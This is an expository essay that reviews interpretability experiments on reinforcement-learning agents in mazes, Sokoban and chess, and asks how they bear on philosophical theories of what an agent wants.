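*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the maze agents from Langosco and colleagues' choice tests. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The agent's network has 3.5 million parameters and chooses each move based on an image of the maze.

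Mini and colleagues put the cheese outside this block and collected 5,239 runs in which the mouse came to a *decision square*, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. Predictions from a formula using three distances were right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was near the top right-hand corner, and when it was near the decision square, both in steps and in a straight line.

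The effect of straight-line distance is surprising because the mouse can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues suggest, on thin evidence, that seeing cheese nearby attracts the mouse even when the route is long. Dropping straight-line distance from the formula lowers its accuracy only to 81.7%, and dropping the number of steps lowers it only to 81.9%, because the two usually rise together. When they fitted the formula to 12 similar agents, straight-line distance had no weight for three and the opposite effect for one.

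A layer about halfway through the network produces 128 *channels*, each a 16×16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. By inspecting these grids, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were most active where the cheese was. They then replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choices mainly, but not only, by encoding where the cheese is.

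Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse by changing one of the layer's 32,768 activations. When they set one activation in channel 55 to 5.5, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured the effect by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct route to the target. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, this was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

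These numbers are per-step probabilities, not success rates. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow a ten-step route without a detour only about 1.3% of the time, or about 2.6% at 0.695. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to reach.

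In another experiment, Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the activations as the mouse moved through the maze made it much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding the vector made no difference. They made a "top-right vector" in a similar way, using a maze with an open path to the top right-hand corner. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to do so.

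### What a cheese channel might encode

High activity at one point in a cheese channel could mean "cheese is there", "go there" or "that is good". Raising the activation might redirect the mouse in all three cases, so the experiment with channel 55 doesn't show which is correct.

Some other results best fit the interpretation that the activations mean "cheese is there". Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. When Mini and colleagues copied in cheese-channel activations from a maze with the cheese in the bottom right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway, as it often does when real cheese is far from the top right. If the activations meant "go there", the mouse should have gone to the bottom right, unless the top right attracted it more strongly.

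If the activations measured how good the cheese was, adding the cheese vector might have made the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly. It didn't, but that may be because the later layers stop responding to increases once the activations are high enough.

During training, cheese always earned the same reward, so its presence and its value never varied separately. A researcher could train a mouse on two foods, one worth 10 and the other 2, that appear equally often in every part of the maze. A channel that encodes only the location of food should respond equally to both, while one that encodes value should respond more to the food worth 10. The researcher would also have to train a second mouse with the rewards swapped, since a channel might respond more to one food because of its appearance.

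Retraining the mouse to avoid cheese could distinguish "cheese is there" from the other two meanings. Raising the channel's activity at some square should then drive the mouse away from that square if activity still means "cheese is there", but attract the mouse if it means "go there" or "that is good". But retraining could change what the channel encodes, so the researcher would first have to check that the channel still tracked the cheese.

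### Plans in Sokoban agents

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. This makes planning ahead useful.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban well without a built-in search or model of the game. Its network runs through three layers three times before each move and keeps a memory between moves. The researchers trained one probe to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen. The probes predicted far better from the network's activations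 than from the raw board. Together, their predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets.

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. As a control, they used vectors of similar length from random, untrained probes. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

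| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way, trained probe | Agent walks the long way, random probe | Agent pushes a box the long way, trained probe | Agent pushes a box the long way, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Their success varied greatly between probes. The trained vectors worked much better, so the content of the edit matters as well as its size. The 200 levels of each type were 25 original designs in eight orientations, so they provide less independent evidence than 200 separate designs would.

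In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found similar plans in another network of this design without using probes. In 59 of its 96 channels, high activity on a square means the agent will move, or push a box, in a certain direction from there. Erasing the information these channels carried over from earlier moves reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 channels picked at random from the 59.

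Editing the channels also changed the agent's next move more reliably than editing with probe vectors. For channels that track boxes, the success rate was 86.3%, compared with 82.5% for the corresponding probe. For channels that track the agent, it was 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

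These experiments show that the agent represents a plan and acts on it, but not that it represents a reason for preferring that plan. Similarly, a list of turns can determine a delivery driver's route even if nothing on the list indicates that the route is the cheapest.

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such a reason in how the network builds its plans. Activity spreads forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activity, which can spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete, the one with the stronger activity suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active in a test level. They therefore compare the activity to an action value, which also helps select one action over another.

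Unlike a correct action value, the activity in these channels doesn't account for the length of the route. Each step in Sokoban reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so the action value should be lower for a longer route. The agent usually takes the shorter route anyway, because activity spreads only a few squares at a time and connects a nearby box and target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this finding to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

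The agent therefore tends to choose short routes, although these channels contain no estimate that short routes are better. A probe might still predict a route's length accurately by counting the active squares, and Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the value head does something similar. If so, the length would affect the agent's forecast without being the reason for its choice.

### Look-ahead in Leela

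Leela's recent networks are *transformers*, the design behind most language models. They keep separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called *attention heads* move information between squares. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether one of these networks uses information about future moves when it plays without search.

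The experiment used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a much smaller one doesn't. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Counting both players' moves, the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues used patching in their first test. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as adding a pawn, that made the winning move bad but hardly affected the smaller network's choice. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the change in the winning move's log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the move's probability.

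Patching the third move's destination square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues patched the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square. This lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 37%.

The second test ablated attention heads. One head often moves information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight between those two destinations to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero.

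Jenner and colleagues also identified 78 heads that follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, they took the heads for the piece making the third move and stopped them from passing on information from that move's destination square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

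The third test used a probe trained to predict the destination of the third move. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

Together, the tests are good evidence that the network uses information about the third move in these puzzles. The evidence is weaker for other positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In the rest, the effects were smaller, and the single attention weight mattered less than the other 4,095 combined. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider alternative lines, but that this depends strongly on the position.

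A network can represent a winning line without choosing it. Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three tests on puzzles where Leela's middle layers favour the solution but its final output doesn't. The look-ahead still worked, and steering against the network's preference for safe play recovered most of the solutions.

### Splitting Leela's network into features

Jenner and colleagues worked with squares and attention heads, each of which may serve several purposes. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead split the activity of a newer Leela network into many *sparse features*, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained a simpler substitute for each of the two main components in every layer. Each substitute has 16,384 possible features but uses only 30 on any square. One feature, for example, marks squares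 that an enemy rook guards along a row.

In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives another move, a pawn capture. The researchers edited several features to find out why.

| Change | Probability of the checkmating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block information about White's bishop, which supports the queen on h7 | 23.4% |
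| Mark h7 as guarded by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Ablate the feature for White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove the pawn from the board | 91.7% |

The rook edit works as expected, since the queen's capture would no longer be checkmate if the rook could take back. The pawn's effect is stranger because the pawn has no part in the checkmate. Lin and colleagues propose that the pawn makes White's position look secure, so the network overvalues defence and misses the immediate win. The edits show that information about the pawn lowers the probability of the checkmate, but their explanation for this depends on how they interpret several other features.

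Different moves depend on largely separate features in the network. In random positions, the network's two preferred moves share about 13 of their 100 most influential features, so a researcher can often change the support for one move without greatly affecting the other.

Both studies concern the choice of moves, not the prediction of the game's result. Jenner and colleagues did not test the value head, and Lin and colleagues analysed the policy network. The policy and value heads share the layers below them, so many of these edits would probably change the predicted result too. Measuring both outputs after each edit would show whether a feature changes the choice of move by changing the predicted result.

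Two of Lin and colleagues' features, "High Value" and "Low Value", come closer to a general representation of "good". "High Value" tends to be active across the whole board when the predicted value is above 0.8, and "Low Value" tends to be active when it is below −0.8. They fit the first sense of "good", a high predicted result. Because they describe the whole position, strengthening one might affect every move similarly and leave the choice unchanged, much as the value of a state cancels out of an advantage. A feature that represents how good the position would be after a particular move would be more relevant to the choice.

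### Edits that create unnatural activations

The main objection to all these experiments, which McGrath and colleagues raised about AlphaZero, is that an edit can produce activations unlike any in training. The network's behaviour might then show only how it responds to interference. For example, when Mini and colleagues edited channel 55 in a maze with cheese, it indicated cheese in one place while the other ten channels still indicated it in another, although no maze in training had two pieces of cheese.

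Patching reduces this problem by using activations from real inputs, although the combination of activations may still be new. Taufeeque and colleagues instead kept activations closer to normal by erasing only the state a channel carried over from earlier moves, then letting the network recalculate the channel's activity from the previous observation.

Random edits control for the amount of interference. The Sokoban experiments used random probe vectors for this, and Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of 11 random channels in the maze agent. This changed the probabilities of the agent's moves by 0.60% on average when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes and by 0.54% when its location was random. For the cheese channels, the changes were 0.88% and 1.26%, so only these channels had a larger effect when the location could differ. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the difference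 is smaller than one would expect if the channels encoded only the cheese's location.

Researchers can also compare an edit with a real change to the game. Ablating the feature for the pawn on g2 had almost the same effect on the checkmating move as taking the pawn off the board. Such a close match is unlikely if the edit just damaged the network. The other moves matched less closely. For example, the probability of the pawn capture fell to 1.20% after the edit and to 0.26% when the pawn was removed.

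Stronger edits are harder to interpret. When Lin and colleagues subtracted the bishop features at twice their normal strength, the probability of the checkmate fell to 0.7%, compared with 23.4% when they only blocked the information. This does more than remove the features, so the larger effect is weaker evidence of what the bishop information normally contributes. The effects of most features grew steadily as they varied the strength of the edit, which makes a sudden breakdown less likely, but an unnatural state can also produce gradual effects.

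It is also useful to check whether the agent can still play well after an edit. Bush and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the agent still solved the level, so an edit that sent the agent along the long route but left it stuck would have counted as a failure.

A small effect can be misleading too. Lin and colleagues found similar bishop features in several layers, so ablating one may change little because the others still carry the information. Their sparse features also leave up to about 40% of the variation in some components' output unexplained, and that part could contain whatever the network uses to rank its moves.

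## Philosophical accounts of what an agent wants

Even if researchers could explain all the activity in Leela's network, including the part that sparse features leave out, they would still have to decide which of the causes of each move, if any, amounts to wanting something. Philosophers disagree about what wanting is, and their theories give different answers for AlphaZero and for the Keys and Chests agent, which kept collecting keys it could not use.

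### Dispositions to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. Pineda-Oliva defends a theory of this kind in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*. On the simplest version of the theory, the Keys and Chests agent wants to pick up keys, because it does so whenever it can. It would not matter whether the agent has a preference for keys or only a habit of approaching them, since a reliable enough habit would be a desire.

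A tendency to do something doesn't seem to be enough for wanting to do it. People who tend to stutter don't necessarily want to. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, cites the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can't give a reason. It would be odd to say that this man wants the radios to be on.

Many philosophers therefore bring in beliefs, and say that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. AlphaZero fits this definition well if we treat its forecasts as beliefs. It plays the move with the best forecast from its search, and changes its move when a longer search changes that forecast. It will give up its queen if that improves the forecast, so any desire it has for queens seems to be instrumental.

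The Keys and Chests agent fits less well. It finds its way to keys in mazes it has never seen, so it isn't repeating a sequence of moves. But its attempts to reach keys it already had suggest it may be drawn to anything that looks like a key.

A researcher could test this by adding striped keys that vanish when the agent touches them and can't open anything. The agent would first train in mazes with more chests than keys, where chasing striped keys wastes time, until it reliably ignored the striped keys. If it later went after surplus plain keys but still ignored striped ones, that would fit a desire to have keys. If it went after both, an attraction to things that look like keys would be the better explanation.

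### A program that brings its queen out early

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system wants whatever it is most useful to assume it wants when predicting its behaviour. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he recalls a chess programmer complaining that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could plan on chasing that queen around the board, even though the program contained no statement or rule about bringing the queen out early.

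Shannon's formula shows how such a tendency could arise. After each side has advanced its king's pawn two squares, White's queen has 4 moves. On h5 it would have 13. The formula adds 0.1 for each legal move, so the nine extra moves are worth 0.9, almost as much as a pawn. Unless the program's short search finds a danger or a better move, it will bring the queen out, even though the formula has no term for doing so.

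If the program were a neural network, a probe could easily detect whether the queen had left its starting square. Another probe might predict whether the queen would move within the next three turns, much as the Sokoban probes predicted where the agent would push a box. Neither probe would have found a state that means "the queen should come out early". Ablating the network's estimate of mobility might stop the early queen moves and so reveal their cause, but that estimate would affect the other pieces too. On Dennett's view, the programmer's remark would still be true.

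Dennett made this point against Jerry Fodor, who argued that an organism follows a rule only if a representation of the rule helps to cause its behaviour. Dennett asks whether a fish computes its depth. A diving bell also settles at a certain depth through ever smaller corrections, and nobody thinks it calculates anything. Dennett (1988), reviewing a later book by Fodor, describes the opposing view as the claim that beliefs and desires are real states with definite contents and effects. If Fodor is right, researchers who fail to find a desire for queens in AlphaZero have some evidence that it has none. If Dennett is right, they may have looked for the wrong kind of thing, like a bank customer who looks for "anti-dollars" in the vault after hearing of an overdraft.

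On the interpretive view, a researcher would test whether AlphaZero wants queens by comparing how well two models predict its moves. The first would use only the real chances of winning after each move, which the researcher could estimate by playing many games on from the resulting positions. The second would add a bonus for keeping the queen. If the bonus improved predictions in new games, that would be evidence that AlphaZero wants queens, even if no probe could find such a desire. But the bonus would also improve predictions where AlphaZero overestimates its chances with a queen, so the researcher would have to decide whether a desire or a mistaken belief explained its choices more simply.

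The Keys and Chests agent raises the same issue. It can be described as wanting keys, or as wanting to open chests and believing that every key will open one. These descriptions lead to similar predictions in mazes that contain both keys and chests, but in a maze with keys and no chests, only the first gives the agent an obvious reason to collect anything. If the two descriptions predicted equally well in every possible maze, then on Dennett's approach there would be no further fact for a probe to discover.

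### Desire as what drives learning

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder tie desire to learning instead. As Pober describes their theory, to desire something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. In their example, Juan, a beginner dancing with a more experienced partner, steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a signal that reinforces the step, Juan desires the smile, or the approval it signifies.

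This signal depends on the difference between what an agent expected and what it got. de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the usual formula, leaving out discounting:

$$\delta = \left[r + V(s')\right] - V(s)$$

A mouse hears a sound, $s$, and then receives cheese, $s'$, with a reward $r$ of 1. If the mouse expected nothing, $\delta$ is positive, and the value of the sound goes up.

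Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the part of the system that registers reward when it arrives. On their account, the man with the radios has no desire to turn them on, because doing so isn't a reward for him. The Keys and Chests agent has no desire for keys either, since only chests brought it reward. A key could still produce a learning signal. If the agent's critic estimates the value at 0.5 before the agent picks up a key and at 0.6 afterwards, $\delta$ is $0 + 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$. But that signal comes entirely from the change in expected reward.

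Pober thinks that Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with the wrong part of the reward system. He describes Marge, who is disgusted by the thought of frogs' legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Her reward system was already set up to respond to the taste, so their theory seems to imply that she desired frogs' legs all along. In Pober's version, a person desires something when their reward system *expects* it to be rewarding, so Marge's desire begins only once she has learned to expect this.

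According to Pober, addicts' reward systems consistently predict more reward from a drug than it delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder treat this as a faulty prediction that leaves the addict's desires unchanged, while Pober thinks it affects the desire itself. The agent that collects surplus keys may have a similar fault. If it expects each key to lead to another chest, it is making a mistake on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, but on Pober's it might want the keys. A critic's output alone can't settle this, because it combines the reward expected from the key itself and the reward expected from chests into one total.

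The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more general objection to theories that base desire on learning. Under such a theory, a creature that can't move or feel can still have desires, as long as it represents things and learns in the right way. A program that only watched chess games, and learned from a reward of 1 whenever White won, might then want White to win.

Both versions also face a problem once training stops. People keep their desires while they are asleep, and Schroeder explains this by treating a desire as a lasting arrangement of the reward system, in which a representation of the desired thing would contribute to a learning signal if it occurred. Pober compares this arrangement to a light bulb with a switch, which is still there when nobody presses it. A trained AlphaZero no longer has such an arrangement, because the code that changed its parameters is not part of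 the program that plays. Taken strictly, the original theory implies that AlphaZero wants nothing, although it plays just as it did at the end of training. Pober's version may do slightly better because the forecasts remain, but they no longer belong to a system that learns.

A defender could reply that AlphaZero would learn again if someone reconnected the training code, but someone could just as easily connect code that rewarded losing. By the defender's reasoning, AlphaZero would then want to lose, yet its play and activations would stay the same until training updated its parameters. The supposed desire would explain none of the moves it made before that update. The theory is easier to test on an agent that is still learning. If keys went on reinforcing the agent's behaviour long after they had stopped leading to chests, that would be evidence that they had become rewards. Abdel Sadek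 and colleagues' results suggest that the keys had not become rewards, since enough training with surplus keys removed the tendency to collect them.

Some AI safety researchers avoid the problem by distinguishing an agent's desires from the reward signal that shaped them. They consider agents that choose the plan with the highest learned estimate of desirability. The reward signal only corrects these estimates afterwards. If a plan with an estimate of 10 receives a reward of −5, training lowers the estimate for whatever the agent was representing at the time, which may not be what caused the bad result. The agent's desires can therefore differ from what led to reward, and it need not desire the reward signal itself.

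AlphaZero's search still uses such estimates after training. However, this approach counts anything that leads an agent to choose one option over another as part of its desires, so a forecast that the queen will help AlphaZero win would also count. Finding out whether AlphaZero values queens for their own sake would require a narrower definition. A researcher could still test whether the estimates guide choices by adding 0.1 to the value output whenever AlphaZero's side has a queen. The search should then reject queen sacrifices that would otherwise improve its forecast by less than 0.1. This test wouldn't work on the critic of the Keys and Chests agent, so any learned desires in that agent would have to be in the network that chooses its moves.

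### Where rewards come from

A programmer decided what would earn reward in each of these games, but nobody does this for animals. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, call this the "reward paradox". An apple has a taste, but no separate number arrives with it, so the animal has to work out how good the apple is. They propose that animals represent their current state, $\theta$, and a desired state, $\theta^*$, and that reward is the reduction in the distance between the two:

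$$r = \lVert \theta^* - \theta_t \rVert - \lVert \theta^* - \theta_{t+1} \rVert$$

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food, so its distance from the desired state is 5. One unit of water reduces the distance by about 0.76, and one unit of food by about 0.53, so the animal should drink first. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also learn desired levels, or *setpoints*, for things such as financial stability and moral worth.

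An agent with a setpoint for keys should lose interest in collecting more as it nears that number. In a maze with five chests, the Keys and Chests agent kept collecting keys after it had five, so its setpoint wasn't five. It might have a higher one, which a researcher could test by measuring how long a detour the agent will make for another key when it has none, three or eight. If the detours don't get shorter as it gains keys, that would be evidence against a setpoint. AlphaZero's indifference between two safe wins looks a little like satiety, but a simpler explanation is that its reward can't exceed 1.

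De Font-Reaulx uses the term "goal-based view" for the idea that reward in people is the satisfaction of goals they have acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children do well. He cites Juechems and Summerfield as examples of this view and raises two problems for it. First, people seem to acquire new goals through learning, and learning needs something to aim at. If that has to be an earlier goal, we need to explain where that goal came from, and so on. Second, a wish to prove a difficult theorem works very differently from the simple, innate signals that food produces. Identifying reward with these signals instead would avoid the regress, but love and science would then be only means to more of them, and the best possible life might consist of pressing a button that produced them.

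The regress matters for any claim that the Keys and Chests agent came to treat keys as rewarding. The agent learned its attraction to keys from the reward for chests. If keys are now one of its goals, the learning can't have originally aimed at that goal. A goal-based theorist has to explain how and when something learned as a means became an end.

De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about what he calls *basic value*, the quantity that a mind is trying to maximise. He compares them to retinal signals, which are evidence of how far away an object is but are not the distance itself. Someone who knows that a reward signal is misleading can therefore discount it, as we discount an optical illusion. In standard reinforcement learning, reward is both the training signal and the quantity the agent should maximise, so neither AlphaZero nor the Keys and Chests agent has the distinction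 between reward and basic value built in.

To test whether an agent treats reward as evidence, a researcher could train an agent with memory in mazes where a red light sometimes shows that the reward counter is broken. While the light was on, chests would give ten times the usual reward. A standard agent should learn to seek out these chests. An agent that treated reward as evidence, and had already learned what the light meant, should ignore the extra reward.

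### Learning from consequences

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that whether a system has goals depends on how it came to behave as it does. He begins with Fred Dretske's theory of action. Suppose a bird finds that red pellets taste good and learns to peck at them. One of its internal states correlates with red pellets, and learning has made that state cause pecking because of this correlation. Dretske therefore counts the pecking as an action. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, meets the same condition. Training linked a pattern that correlates with pandas to the label "panda", but AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

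Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if its outputs result from a learning process sensitive to instrumental value, which is the value an action has because it makes a later reward possible. A reinforcement learning agent receives rewards instead of correct answers, and its actions affect what it faces next. Training can therefore reinforce an action that earns nothing itself but makes a later reward possible, such as picking up a key. The goal of such a system is greater total reward. AlexNet, by contrast, learned through *supervised learning*, in which the training program supplies the correct output for each input, and its label for one photograph had no effect on which photograph came next.

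On this account, the Keys and Chests agent had the goal of earning reward from chests, and it failed to achieve that goal when it collected surplus keys. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory gives a similar answer, but Butlin's answer doesn't change when training stops. Butlin states that a system with fixed parameters is still an agent because of its history. He also accepts that a network trained by supervised learning to copy an agent's every move would not be an agent, even if the two behaved identically.

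AlphaZero is harder to classify. Both of its heads learn by matching targets that the training program supplies, as AlexNet does. On this basis alone, the value head would be a product of supervised learning, and neither it nor its forecasts would have a goal.

The targets, however, come from games that AlphaZero played itself. Butlin accepts that a simple method called Monte Carlo control is sufficient for agency. A system using this method plays many complete episodes, averages the total reward that followed each action, and then favours the actions with higher averages. AlphaZero's training is similar in that the results of its games change how it plays the next ones. The best candidate for an agent is therefore the whole system of network, search and self-play. The value head would have the function of forecasting results within that system without being an agent itself, as a heart has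 the function of pumping blood.

Suppose, though, that a researcher saved every position, search probability and result used in AlphaZero's training, then trained a second network on these records in the same order and from the same starting parameters. Every update would be the same, so the finished networks would be identical, and no probe, choice test or edit could distinguish them. But the first would belong to a system that learned from the consequences of its own moves, while the second would have learned from a fixed set of records, like the copy that Butlin says is not an agent.

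Connecting the second network to AlphaZero's search might make the combination an agent, because Butlin also allows for reasoning that is sensitive to instrumental value. Butlin (2023) adds in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learning systems that search forward with a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

A researcher could test whether this kind of history matters for behaviour by training some maze agents through their own play and others only on recordings of that play. Once both groups made the same choices in familiar mazes, the researcher would move them to new ones. If only the first group still reached the reward, Butlin's distinction would help predict behaviour. If the groups did equally well, Butlin could still call only the first group agents, but the distinction would have no practical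 use in these mazes.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes a different essential property, the ability to model what would result from one's possible actions. AlphaZero's search does this before every move, regardless of how its network learned. For the Keys and Chests agent, a researcher would need to look inside the network. They could try training a probe to predict what the agent would reach by the route it doesn't take at a fork in the maze. If patching that information changed the agent's choice, the agent would probably meet this condition too.

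### How an agent divides the possibilities

In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that people's values lie partly in how they divide up situations and options before evaluating them. Her example is Masha, who has given up the religious law she grew up with and no longer objects to mixing meat and dairy. When Masha plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, rather than, say, whether to have something spicy. The question affects what she eats, so Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values her former way of life.

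For some artificial agents, Aronowitz accepts that these divisions only reflect the reward. Imagine three robots in a hedge maze: one trims the hedges, one looks for the way out and one clears the paths. The first has to represent the height of the hedges, the second needs only a floor plan, and the third has to represent the weight of each obstacle. An observer could probably guess each robot's job from what it represents. But if the designers chose each representation $c$ to suit the job, they could simply have looked for the highest value of this expression:

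$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

$U(\pi_c)$ is the expected return from the best policy the robot can form using the representation, and $C(c)$ is the cost of using it.

This helps to explain why the agent doesn't distinguish surplus keys from useful ones. No key was surplus in training, so representing the difference would have used resources without any benefit. An agent that doesn't represent the difference can't prefer useful keys, whatever it values. Aronowitz would call a person who said he cared about birds ambivalent about them if he consistently ignored the differences between windows that matter for their safety. The agent's failure to distinguish the keys can be explained more simply by its reward and training mazes, so there is less reason to treat the failure as part of what the agent values.

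This account gives concept probes a more direct role for AlphaZero, because they show which distinctions are easy to extract from its network. If the network represents threats to the queen in detail, it may do so because those threats matter to its play. But training on game results produced this representation, so it probably reflects the reward as well.

A better test would use an agent whose reward has changed, as Masha's convictions did. Brown and Young's maze agents come close, because many of them still favoured features of the first object they had trained on after further training on another. A researcher could retrain the Keys and Chests agent in mazes where chests open without keys, and compare it with an agent trained only in such mazes. Once both opened chests equally well, the researcher could use a probe to check whether the retrained agent still distinguished carrying a key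 from not carrying one, and an edit to check whether this distinction affected its route. If it did, and the other agent showed no such effect, the distinction would have outlasted the reward that produced it, as Masha's did. If the distinction had disappeared, it had probably only reflected the reward.
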